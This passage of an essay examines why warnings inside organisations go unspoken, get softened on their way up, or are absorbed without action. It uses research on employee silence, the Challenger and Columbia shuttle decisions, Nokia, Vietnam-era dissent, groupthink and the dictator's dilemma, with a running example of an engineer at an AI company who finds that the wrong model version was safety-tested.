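A low number of reports can mean that there are few problems or that many go unreported. An executive needs another source to tell which, such as an auditor who checks a random sample of records for unreported errors. An AI company that receives three safety reports in a year also needs such a source. The hospital study covered only a few units, so it is better evidence that report counts can mislead in this way than of how often they do.

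Psychological safety may be most valuable for the warnings people are unsure about. Edmondson describes research by Enno Siemsen and colleagues at several American manufacturing and service companies, which found that people in a psychologically safe workplace speak up even when they lack confidence in what they know. An engineer whose warning about a new model has a one-in-ten chance of being right is in this position. Edmondson also argues that managers are wrong to worry that psychological safety means lower standards. In her view, a team can have high standards with or without it, but people held to high standards without it become anxious and hide their problems.

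### How much of the evidence is self-reported

This field is now large enough for regular reviews and meta-analyses. Knoll and colleagues drew on several of these, including Morrison's 2014 review, when they named feelings of vulnerability and futility as the two most important reasons for silence. An employee may feel vulnerable, for instance, if a manager has reacted badly before. Morrison reviewed the field again in 2023, in *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later*. By then many researchers were studying silence in its own right rather than as the absence of voice. The distinction is useful because an employee can speak up often about minor problems and still keep quiet about a serious one.

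Most of the evidence in this section comes from employees describing themselves. In the Portuguese survey, the same people rated their manager, their own beliefs and their own silence over the previous six weeks. Someone who is fed up with her job may give gloomy answers to all three, which makes them appear related even if her manager did not contribute to her silence.

Results can depend on who is asked. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, found that the unspoken rules predicted how much employees said they spoke up, but barely predicted how much supervisors said those employees spoke up. Supervisors are poor judges too, since they can't count concerns that nobody told them about and may forget the ones they disliked. Glassenberg instead asked people to respond to an imaginary situation. Their beliefs did not predict whether they would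 speak up, though he later decided that the situation had actually measured their willingness to help someone.

There is strong evidence that many employees have kept quiet about something important and that they blame fear and futility. They may well be right about their own motives, but there is much less evidence on how many more would speak if their managers changed. According to *The Courage to Be Candid* in MIT Sloan Management Review, the more courage people think an act requires, the less often it happens, but this also depends partly on how people see their own workplace.

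### When everyone waits for someone else

Often several people know about the same problem, which the engineer's calculation doesn't take into account. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and felt just as unable to raise it (76 per cent, though the paper prints 74). The researchers counted unclear answers as a "no", so the true number may be higher. A woman at an internet consulting firm recalled that everybody there had known about a problem, nobody had spoken up and many people had quit.

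Employees can be less likely to report a problem when they know that colleagues are also aware of it. If the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that someone else who opened the file will report the problem, her own report makes only half as much difference, and her average gain from speaking falls from 5 to 2.5. Her colleagues may be making the same calculation about her.

Morrison and Milliken had proposed a theory of such situations in 2000 and called them organisational silence. They argued that by watching what happens to others and talking about it, employees come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. They expected this to happen more in centralised organisations and in those where managers and junior staff come from different demographic groups. Some of the later interviews show how the belief spreads. One woman at a financial firm had heard how the boss answered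 a colleague who complained, and concluded that she would get nowhere either. *Sounds of Silence* also cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

Employees in this position may also say things they don't believe, because they expect others to disapprove of the truth. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, the subject of his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). An example is the colleague who says "looks good to me" at the launch meeting while doubting the result. He does more harm than if he had said nothing, because he gives everyone else in the room another reason to think that the test was sound and that anyone who doubted it would be alone.

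In Kuran's theory, someone deciding what to say in public weighs how it will affect the decision, how it will affect his reputation, and how much he values being honest. The first two are close to the two things the engineer weighs, and the third resembles the satisfaction Hirschman described. In a large group, one person's opinion rarely changes the outcome, so he is left weighing his reputation against the value he places on honesty.

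Kuran used this to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including people who had hoped for it. Many citizens who privately opposed their government had supported it in public, so they could not see how many others agreed with them. Once some people protested openly, others found it safer to join in.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such chains in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), with a riot as his main example. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. The engineer's threshold depends on her expected gain and loss from reporting. Suppose each colleague who has already spoken raises the chance that her report changes something by one percentage point, because a second complaint is harder to ignore, and lowers her risk of retaliation by the same amount, because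 it is harder to punish several people than one. After one colleague has spoken, she compares a gain of 6 with a loss of 7.2 and stays quiet. After two, the gain is 7 and the loss is 6.4, so she speaks, which means her threshold is two.

Ten employees might share the same concern but have different thresholds for voicing it. One has a threshold of zero and will speak whatever the others do. The next needs to see one person speak, the next needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs nine. The first person speaks, which is enough for the second. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all ten have spoken.

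If the first person leaves before the meeting, nobody speaks. The other nine are as worried as before and no more timid, but each is waiting for at least one other person to speak first. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 5, so an anonymous survey would find almost no difference between the group that speaks and the group that doesn't, even though an executive would see ten critics in one case and none in the other.

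Removing someone else has a smaller effect:

| Threshold of the person who leaves | How many of the other nine speak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 |

Having one more person who is willing to speak first can keep a group from falling silent when someone leaves. If two of the ten will speak before anyone else has, and the other eight wait until one, two and so on up to eight people have spoken, then any one person can leave and the remaining nine will all still speak.

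Hirschman argued that the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first. They are presumably also among the most likely to speak up first. Even a company that punishes no one can therefore lose the person who would have spoken up first, because she may move to another team or take a better job.

Granovetter's model simplifies the group. People care who has spoken as well as how many, and one respected senior engineer might persuade more colleagues than three new recruits. A single warning is also enough if the manager who hears it acts on it. The chain also depends on people seeing each other speak. If concerns go to the manager in private, each of the ten may think no one else has spoken, and then only those with a threshold of zero will write.

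## How warnings weaken on the way up

Suppose the engineer does tell her manager that her colleagues tested the wrong version of the model. At a large company, there might be four managers between her and the executive who can delay the launch. Losses multiply at each step, as they do between noticing a problem and acting on it. If each manager passes on 80 per cent of the severity of what he heard, the executive hears about 41 per cent of the original severity.

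The result changes a great deal with the share that each manager passes on:

| Share of the severity each manager passes on | What is left after four managers |
|---|---|
| 95% | 81% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 24% |

Suppose the executive delays launches only for warnings above 50. This warning would have reached her at 51 if it had passed through only three managers, but the fourth weakens it to 41 and unknowingly prevents a delay. She can't correct for this by multiplying every warning by 2.4, because she doesn't know how candid the managers were. A warning that reaches her at 41 may have started at 100 if each manager passed on 80 per cent, or at 62 if each passed on 90 per cent.

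Real warnings don't come with a number, and managers sometimes exaggerate them. But most changes probably make a warning milder, because people dislike whoever brings them bad news and summaries tend to leave out doubts.

### Disliked messengers and short summaries

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Students in their experiment who had to pass on a telephone message were more likely to give all of it if the news was good. The reluctance makes some sense. Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu (2019) found in *Shooting the Messenger* that people disliked someone who told them bad news even if he had plainly not caused it, for example when he only read out the result of a random draw. A manager who passes on a warning risks the same dislike, and his pay may depend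 on the opinion of the person he tells.

Summaries would lose information even if nobody minded bad news. A manager who has to condense ten reports into one page will keep the conclusions and cut the qualifications. In 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers studied whether a piece of foam had damaged its wing during the launch. The board that later investigated the loss of Columbia and its crew criticised one of their slides. Its title suggested that the test data was reassuring. Anyone who passed on only the title would have left out the last lines, which showed that the foam measured 1,920 cubic inches and the pieces used in the tests only 3.

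Some warnings never go up the chain because employees tell each other instead. The management researcher Ethan Burris mapped who talked to whom at American credit unions. He explained in UT News' *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) that a manager at the edge of such a network depends on others to learn what is happening in his own department. At one credit union, the head of human resources was surprised to learn that staff thought they could take problems only to colleagues, not to managers.

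### The O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger

The best-known study of how a warning fails to reach an organisation's decision-makers concerns an earlier shuttle, Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Thiokol's engineers had argued the night before that it was too cold to launch, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about their objection.

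In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had conformed to the rules and customs of their workplace, and that this conformity had led to the disaster. She found no deliberate wrongdoing. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules to stay on schedule, but she learned from the records that the rules allowed many of the apparent violations.

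Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint in the boosters. The second ring was there in case the first one failed. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage either of them, but it did so repeatedly:

| When | What the engineers found | Why they accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | In tests, a ring that had lost 0.095 inches still sealed |
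| 1984 | Similar damage on several flights | They now expected it, and it stayed within the limit |
| January 1985 | Soot had got past a first ring after the coldest launch so far | The second ring had held, and such cold seemed unlikely to return |
| April 1985 | A first ring had failed to seal, and gas had damaged the second | They blamed a fault in assembly and made the leak test stricter |

Each time, the engineers noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, studied it, judged the risk acceptable and let the next shuttle fly. They then judged the next anomaly against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In 1981 any damage was a surprise, but by 1985 the engineers mainly wanted to know whether new damage was worse than before. They still ran tests and calculated safety margins. Thiokol's engineers, including some who later opposed the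 launch, had helped make the case for continuing to fly.

Every safe return also made the earlier decisions look correct, though it was weaker evidence than it seemed. Challenger's last mission was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the first 24 would all have returned safely about 38 per cent of the time (0.96 to the power of 24).

Something similar could happen at the engineer's company. Suppose a team trains a model for a few more days, compares the two versions carefully, finds almost no difference, and releases the new one without repeating the safety tests. Next time, skipping the tests after a week of extra training seems normal, then after three weeks, and eventually nobody compares the versions.

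Vaughan used a second term, structural secrecy, for the way the division of labour and reporting rules hide what some people know from others, although nobody is trying to keep a secret. Before each launch, Thiokol and NASA held reviews at successively higher levels. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, so the papers became shorter at each level. In the papers on the O-rings, senior officials mostly saw that people who understood the joint had judged the risk acceptable, and saw little of the argument behind that judgement.

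### The teleconference on the night before

Thirty-four people at Thiokol, Marshall and the launch site in Florida joined a teleconference on the evening of 27 January to discuss a forecast of temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers thought that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal the joint in time. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the rings on the coldest flight so far, which also had the worst soot leak.

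The managers at Marshall objected that the engineers' own figures did not show that cold was to blame, because soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. One of them asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. NASA's engineers and managers were used to settling such arguments with numbers. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who knew most about the seals, admitted he could not quantify his concern and said only that the cold was "away from goodness".

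The charts that evening concentrated on flights with damaged rings. Nobody on the call had compiled the available data on undamaged flights, which would have made the link between cold and damage much easier to see. The presidential commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague made their case again. A senior manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers in charge agreed to recommend launching without asking the engineers to vote. When the line reopened, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

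The people at the other two sites had not heard the private discussion and did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. Some of Marshall's engineers also had doubts but did not raise them on the call, so each group underestimated how many people were worried. Marshall's managers did not tell their superiors about the argument. In Vaughan's reading, the rules did not require them to, because the managers considered the matter settled at their own level.

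Boisjoly instead blamed pressure from NASA, Thiokol's customer, and said that the managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by making the engineers show that a launch would be unsafe. Vaughan thought that the managers had held the engineers to the same standard of evidence as always. In her favour, the records show years of accepted damage before there was any pressure about that launch. But the managers' half-hour in private is harder to see as ordinary rule-following, because they overruled their engineers without any new data. Even if Boisjoly was right, the managers need not have believed that the shuttle would fail.

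### Who feared whom at Nokia

NASA's managers and engineers lost the warning mostly without anyone lying, but at Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, fear led some managers to mislead their superiors deliberately. When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones that year. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third, and it later stopped making phones. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) uses 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to explain why Nokia had no good response to the iPhone.

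Senior people at Nokia knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had fairly good specifications for it, so ignorance of the market was not the main problem. When an analyst reported that Nokia had no touch screens, the chief executive forwarded the email to his subordinates and told them to act. But he and his colleagues misjudged how quickly their own company could produce a rival.

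Nokia's top managers were afraid of competitors and investors. One said that executives who miss their quarterly targets soon lose their jobs. They pressed their staff to work faster but did not tell them how worried they were, partly because admitting that Nokia's operating system was inferior would have damaged sales and morale. Many middle managers therefore thought that Nokia was still ahead and saw little reason to argue over delays.

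Middle managers were more afraid of people inside the company. They told stories of a chairman who shouted at staff in front of their colleagues, and of another executive who pounded a table until the fruit flew off it. They also feared each other, since anyone who contradicted a colleague in front of the chief executive could expect to be contradicted in turn. One unit that knew it would be late kept quiet, hoping to ask for six more weeks without taking the blame once another unit had admitted to a delay. One manager remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to make it look better before he showed it to more senior executives.

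A top manager described the result. The phones came out one or two years late, but people always said they were one or two months away. Nobody began a major six-month improvement, because it would have seemed like a long delay to a phone they thought was nearly finished. If the executives had known how late the phone would be, they would have had time for three or four such improvements in two years.

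Top managers also preferred people who gave them good news. One software manager said that whenever he refused an impossible deadline, someone else promised to meet it, and the executives then cut his responsibilities. A few managers were less afraid. One software leader could be blunt because he had made millions of euros, but his colleagues sidelined him, so being unafraid was not enough to get him heard.

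Nokia's executives were easier to mislead because few of them understood software. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Steve Jobs at Apple, who also frightened his staff but knew the product well enough to be hard to fool. They did not interview people at Apple, so the comparison is tentative, but it is plausible because an executive who can read the log file herself depends less on what layers of managers choose to tell her.

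The interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, when everyone knew that Nokia had failed and many people had a reason to blame somebody else. To guard against this, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events and compared their answers with documents from the time. They showed their explanation to 23 of the interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings, though people who recognised the story may have been more willing to reply.

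The fear was probably real, but it is less clear how much of the failure it caused. Nokia's operating system was old and hard to improve, and most other established phone makers, including Motorola and Sony Ericsson, lost ground in the same years. A better-informed board might still have lost to Apple. Vuori and Huy later studied how Nokia changed direction. According to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), the board set new rules for its conversations with top managers and asked for many options instead of a single plan. It also nudged managers to look at data that conflicted with their instincts.

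### How managers rate the people who challenge them

Subordinates may fear a bad reaction that never comes. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) compared how managers react to two kinds of employee voice. Employees use challenging voice to change an accepted policy or practice, and supportive voice to defend one. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies.

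He first collected data on 281 restaurant managers and the supervisors who assessed them. Supervisors gave better ratings to managers who spoke up supportively and tended to give worse ones to managers who challenged them. This alone doesn't show that challenging a supervisor leads to a bad rating, because people who are doing badly may have more to complain about.

An experiment helps separate the two. Burris asked 45 business students and working professionals to play the manager and assess an employee from written materials. They rated the employee who challenged as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less willing to adopt that employee's ideas. He then had 51 teams of four undergraduates plan how to supply a bookstore chain's new music department, with each student in a different management role. Leaders again gave lower ratings to members who challenged, and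 supported their suggestions less. These were short exercises, mostly with students, but the results pointed the same way as those from the restaurants.

One possible reason warnings weaken is that managers lack confidence. In a field study for *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel found that managers who doubted their ability to do the job asked for less input, and that their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, people who imagined being a manager who felt unequal to the role were less inclined to ask for opinions or act on them, and thought less of an employee who offered one. The researchers traced this to defensiveness, since someone who already suspects that he is a poor manager hears a suggestion for improvement as confirmation.

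A new head of testing at an AI company that has doubled in size in a year may feel this way. The people who know most about the tests are also the most able to expose what he doesn't know.

Even confident managers may see little use in a warning they can't act on. Sherf, Tangirala and Venkataramani (2019), in *Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees*, argued that managers ask for concerns when they have both the power to change things in their team and the freedom to think about the long term. A change usually disrupts work at once and brings benefits later, so a manager under pressure for quick results has reason to avoid hearing concerns. According to Maryland Smith's *Why Your Boss Can't Hear You* (2019), they tested this in experiments with 160 students and 424 working adults, and in two surveys of employees paired with their managers. All four studies supported the argument.

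The two explanations call for different remedies. If the head of testing is insecure, supporting or replacing him might help. If he has a deadline on Friday and no authority to delay a launch, his replacement will have the same reasons not to ask. Surveys and studies using imagined jobs can show that both happen, but they are a poor guide to which is more common.

Employees who felt close to their managers were no more likely to raise concerns, and the managers were no more receptive when they did, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows*. The researchers, who observed both employees and managers, had expected a good relationship to help with both.

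Managers probably find warnings harder to listen to than suggestions. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviews 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up. It separates suggestions for improvement from warnings about harm, and notes that a manager may miss the good intention behind a warning because it makes him defensive. It also criticises researchers' use of "endorsement" for many different reactions. A manager who says in an experiment that he supports a warning might listen to it politely in a real company and do nothing.

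### When it makes sense to discount a warning

Managers who discount warnings are often right. Suppose a company receives 200 warnings in a year, of which four are correct, and checking each warning costs 1 unit. A manager who dismisses them all unread will be right 98 per cent of the time. Checking them all costs 200 units, or 50 for each danger found, so it is worthwhile if a missed danger costs more than 50 units. This assumes that a check always gives the right answer and that dealing with the danger in time costs little.

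Nobody knows what share of real warnings is correct, and it surely varies between companies. As a rough comparison, UT News reported that employees of the computer maker Dell had submitted more than 4,800 ideas to an internal website, of which Dell had used about 150, or 3 per cent. Most of these were suggestions rather than warnings, and an unused idea isn't necessarily a bad one. But even a company that actively invites ideas will reject most of them.

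The people who can judge warnings also have limited time. If four of 200 warnings point to real dangers and these people can check only 50, chosen at random, they will find one of the four on average. If every manager passed every doubt upwards at full strength, the executive would soon stop reading them. A manager who knows the work can recognise a false alarm, so some of the softening between layers is useful.

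Suppose managers give each of the 200 warnings a quick look, which takes a tenth of the effort of a full check, and drop 99 of them. They are fairly good at this but drop one of the four correct warnings by mistake. The quick looks take as much effort as 20 full checks, and the remaining 101 warnings each get a full check, so the total effort equals 121 full checks.

| What the company does | Cost of looking and checking | Dangers missed | Cheapest if a missed danger costs |
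|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | 4 | Less than about 40 |
| Takes a quick look, then checks the rest | 121 | 1 | Between about 40 and 79 |
| Checks everything | 200 | 0 | More than 79 |

Quick rejection is sensible for complaints about the layout of a form. But if a missed danger costs 10,000, the company saves 79 by sorting the warnings first and loses 10,000 on the warning it dropped. The engineer's warning also has a one in ten chance of being right, five times the average for warnings here.

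The case for sorting depends on managers dropping the warnings least likely to be right. Burris, Fast and Sherf found that managers reacted to other things, such as whether an idea challenged them, how secure they felt and how much time they had. If these factors are unrelated to whether a warning is correct, dropping 99 of the 200 warnings loses about two of the four dangers instead of one, and sorting is never the cheapest choice. The company does better to check nothing if a missed danger costs less than 50, and to check everything if it costs more.

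Even a fair-minded executive needs details to tell which warnings are serious. By the time the engineer's message has become "a versioning question", it no longer includes which model the team tested or what the test was for, so it looks much like the 196 warnings that turn out to be nothing.

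## How organisations absorb dissent without acting on it

Suppose the executive who can delay the launch receives the engineer's message in full. The executive thanks her, invites her to the next launch meeting and asks her there whether anything else worries her. The company then launches on the announced date, still without having tested the release version. Nobody has punished the engineer or misunderstood her, and she may go home feeling that the company takes her seriously.

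One of the best accounts of this kind of failure is James Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Thomson asked how able and well-meaning American officials had produced a Vietnam War policy he thought calamitous, and what had become of the people who doubted it. According to the Overseas Press Club, he had worked for three senior State Department officials in turn from 1961 to 1964, and then spent two years on the staff of the National Security Council.

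### Where the experts on Vietnam went

The government had few experts on Vietnam to begin with. From 1954 it staffed its Saigon embassy mostly with French speakers whose experience was in Europe and who could talk to the urban elite but not to peasants.

Diplomats also had reason to be careful about what they reported. During the Second World War, some of their colleagues had written frankly from China about the failings of the Chinese Nationalists, and Senate committees later publicly attacked them for it. Thomson thought that more than a decade later, the memory still discouraged diplomats from reporting candidly on the strength of the communist Viet Cong guerrillas and the weakness of South Vietnam's government. This is a chilling effect, in which people who were not punished themselves keep quiet because they saw what happened to someone else.

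As Vietnam became more important, the remaining experts had less say. Sensitive questions went to senior generalists, who skimmed briefing papers in the back seats of limousines. In a crisis, those papers were considered too sensitive to show even to the experts. Officials also replaced increasingly pessimistic experts with energetic "can-do guys".

Each of these steps has an ordinary justification, such as secrecy or urgency, so experts can be silenced without anyone intending it. An AI company could likewise limit its final launch meeting to a few executives because the plans are confidential. The people who had read the log file would then be absent when the company decided whether to launch.

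### George Ball as house critic

Some doubters remained in senior positions. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to become their devil's advocate. They periodically asked him to state his case, listened, and continued to escalate the war. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters.

Everyone got something out of the arrangement. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right. The others felt good because they had given the case against escalation a full hearing, and the meetings stayed fairly pleasant. Thomson admitted that the arrangement worked on him too. His boss at the White House called him his "favorite dove", which gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

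President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". An affectionate nickname like this makes a critic easier to ignore. If everyone expects Moyers to oppose every air strike, they learn nothing about a particular strike when he opposes it.

In *Groupthink* (1971), the psychologist Irving Janis drew on Thomson to describe two limits on a domesticated dissenter. He could not take his doubts to outsiders or challenge the basic assumptions behind the group's earlier decisions. An engineer under similar limits could ask for a longer test but not question whether the company should release the model at all.

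Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966. A critic who loses every argument may still slow his colleagues down, because they have to prepare an answer to him and may settle for a milder plan. There is no way to know whether Ball had this effect. Johnson may also have considered Ball's arguments seriously and disagreed with them, which a president is entitled to do.

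But giving dissenters a hearing can't do much good if the real choice has already been made elsewhere. In the summer of 1964 Johnson asked his advisers for the widest possible range of options on Vietnam. By Thomson's account, they converged on bombing the North and presented it alongside two phony alternatives that amounted to blowing up the world or running away. An executive who can only launch a model on Tuesday or cancel it is in much the same position. She will launch on Tuesday, though a four-day delay might have been the best choice.

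### The effectiveness trap

Officials who disagreed with the war often said less than they could have, because they wanted to remain "effective". Thomson described effectiveness as a mysterious mixture of training, style and connections, and as the most valuable thing an official had. An official who objected too often would lose it. Officials were therefore tempted to give way on one issue so that they would have influence on a later one. Thomson saw even rich and famous officials, whose place in history was secure, keep quiet for fear of losing their connection with power.

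This can be a sensible plan. In a made-up example, an official can afford one serious objection before his colleagues stop listening to him. He expects three decisions, each with twice as much at stake as the one before:

| Decision | What is at stake | Average gain if his chance of success stays at 20% | Average gain if his chance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending advisers | 100 | 20 | 20 (at 20%) |
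| Starting to bomb | 200 | 40 | 16 (at 8%) |
| Sending ground troops | 400 | 80 | 12 (at 3%) |

He should wait for the third decision if his influence lasts, but object at once if his chance of success falls as in the last column. The stakes double each time, so waiting is better only if his chance falls by less than half.

Thomson gave a reason to expect a steep fall. People who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and the stake grows with each further decision. A self-confident man might change his mind early on, but later he would have to repudiate a series of his own choices. An official also can't be sure which decision will be the last. As long as he expects a more important one next year, he can keep saving his influence until he retires.

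An official who disagrees with a policy could resign and say so publicly, but Thomson pointed out that American officials, unlike ministers in a parliamentary system, have no seat in the legislature to go back to. By staying, they might at least prevent a few bad things. The State Department has since set up a Dissent Channel for staff objections, but a formal route does not by itself remove the fear that objecting will make them ineffective.

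### Doubters who reassured the public

As opposition to the war grew, the White House also used its doubters to calm outside critics, which they did well because they shared many of their worries. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations. He drafted replies to important critics, wrote conciliatory passages for the president's speeches and met delegations of angry Quakers, clergymen, academics and housewives. Thomson received members of the Women's Strike for Peace. Their superiors had told them to keep such people away from busy policymakers.

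In September 1965 Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to add a question mark to the title and lost.

The visitors may have left thinking that someone who understood them was helping to make policy. He didn't have to lie to give them that impression, and he may have hoped that the visitors' arguments would strengthen his own. But the meetings took up time that he, with eleven years' experience of the region, could have spent on the policy itself.

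Thomson was one participant, who stayed in government until 1966 and wrote when the war had already become unpopular. Saying that a subtle process neutralised good people reflects better on him than saying they lacked courage. But he also admitted much that was unflattering, including wishful thinking about the war and his pleasure at being the favourite dove.

### Groupthink and the doubts about it

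Janis thought that close groups could suppress criticism without anyone feeling threatened. He defined groupthink as the way people think when the desire to agree becomes so dominant in a cohesive group that it overrides a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. He listed eight symptoms:

- an illusion of invulnerability
- shared excuses for discounting warnings
- unquestioned belief in the group's own morality
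- stereotyped views of its enemies
- pressure on members who disagree
- self-censorship
- an illusion that everyone agrees
- "mindguards", members who keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest of the group

Several of his examples come from the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. President Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to tell the planners why he objected to the invasion. When Fulbright had finished, Kennedy went on to the next item without asking for reactions. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked for Kennedy, objected strongly in a memorandum but said little at the meetings. The president's brother Robert took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him not to push his objections further, because the president had made up his mind.

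Janis distinguished groupthink from deliberate silence. He argued that members of a close group absorb its norms until they sincerely believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Schlesinger doesn't fit this account very well, because he knew what he thought, had put it in writing, and later reproached himself for keeping quiet.

Experiments have given Janis's theory of groupthink little support. Ramon Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?*, describes a study in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions using a role-playing decision exercise. Two predictions received significant support, and seven results were significant in the opposite direction. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23. Aldag also cites research in which more cohesive groups censored themselves less and disagreed more,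 contrary to what Janis expected.

Other reviewers have been less severe. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed" and noted that studies of real decisions had sometimes supported the theory. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, thought the theory had been a fruitful source of research. Aldag has criticised groupthink since the 1990s, so he is not a neutral judge. Janis also meant his theory for groups under great stress, and volunteers in an exercise are under much less stress than a cabinet planning an invasion.

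But Janis relied mainly on disasters, which can't show how often equally friendly groups make good decisions. Kennedy did move on after Fulbright's speech, whether or not the theory is right. The research doesn't justify assuming that an AI company ignored a warning because its staff got on too well.

### The dictator's dilemma

A leader could punish house critics he finds tiresome, but then he would have trouble learning what anyone thinks. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) uses the Roman emperor Nero as an example. Nero was proud of his lyre playing, and when Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. He had no way of telling whether they admired his playing or his power. The dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about how much they support him, and the more reason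 he has to feel insecure.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) modelled this mathematically in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*. In their model, the public always shows support for a popular ruler, but it may also show support for an unpopular one out of fear, especially under a more repressive regime. Both the ruler and his opponents therefore have to judge how much public support is sincere.

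Suppose the ruler starts out thinking that he has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, and then hears a crowd cheer:

| Chance that the public would cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that he is popular, given that it cheered |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 43% |

In the last row, the ruler has learned almost nothing from the cheering. He can send out his security forces, which is costly and may be unnecessary, or he can do nothing and risk losing power. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu expected support when he addressed a crowd in Bucharest in December 1989, but the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

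Gehlbach and colleagues found that harsher rulers are not always less secure. A very repressive regime already has its security forces ready, so the ruler can protect himself with little extra effort against a revolt that may not be coming. Rulers gamble on applause being sincere only in moderately repressive regimes, and only if they were fairly unlikely to be popular in the first place. In the mildest regimes, people mostly mean what they say, so the ruler does not face this dilemma.

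If an executive punishes critics, she learns about as little from hearing no objections at a launch meeting as a dictator learns from a cheering crowd. Dismissing critics might prevent a staff revolt, as it can for a harsh dictator, but it would not make an unsafe model safer.

In the model, a ruler can also ease the dilemma by holding partly competitive elections, which reveal some discontent under controlled conditions. When he wins, his opponents leave him alone, even though he wins some elections by fraud. A company that permits one critic may get a similar benefit. Outsiders can see that it tolerates disagreement, so they are more likely to take everyone else's silence for approval.

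### Safety teams that exist for show

Whole departments can serve the same purpose as a house critic. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations often adopt departments, professions and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. The paper's examples include research units, personnel departments and safety programmes.

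The official procedures may not suit the actual work, and checking them closely would expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore tend towards decoupling, which means keeping a formal policy for outsiders to see while staff follow other rules in their daily work. Meyer and Rowan describe several ways of doing this. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't check it. They set vague goals, so that a hospital promises to treat patients rather than cure them, and they avoid collecting figures on results. Inspections become a formality. Organisations also highly value people who get along with others, as Jackall's managers did, because colleagues have to settle informally what the rules can't.

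Most of the people involved need not be cynical. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations run on confidence and good faith, with everyone assuming that everyone else is doing their job. This may even be the best way to get people to work hard under unsuitable rules. But an engineer who asks which version of the model her colleagues tested is questioning that assumption, so her question can seem insulting even if she asks it politely.

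Their paper is a theory with illustrations, so it can't show how many organisations work this way. It does suggest that decoupling is more likely where work is hard to judge. The quality of a school's teaching, for example, is harder to judge than that of a car, which customers and governments can inspect. Safety work at an AI company seems closer to teaching, because a year without a disaster may be due to good work or to luck.

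One could test whether a safety team is decoupled by first asking whether it can delay a launch. If it can only advise, it matters who can overrule it and whether that person has to record the reasons. A team with the formal power to stop a release may have learned never to use it, so its record matters too. The best evidence of real influence would be a delay that hurt the company, such as one that made it miss a launch date marketing had already announced.

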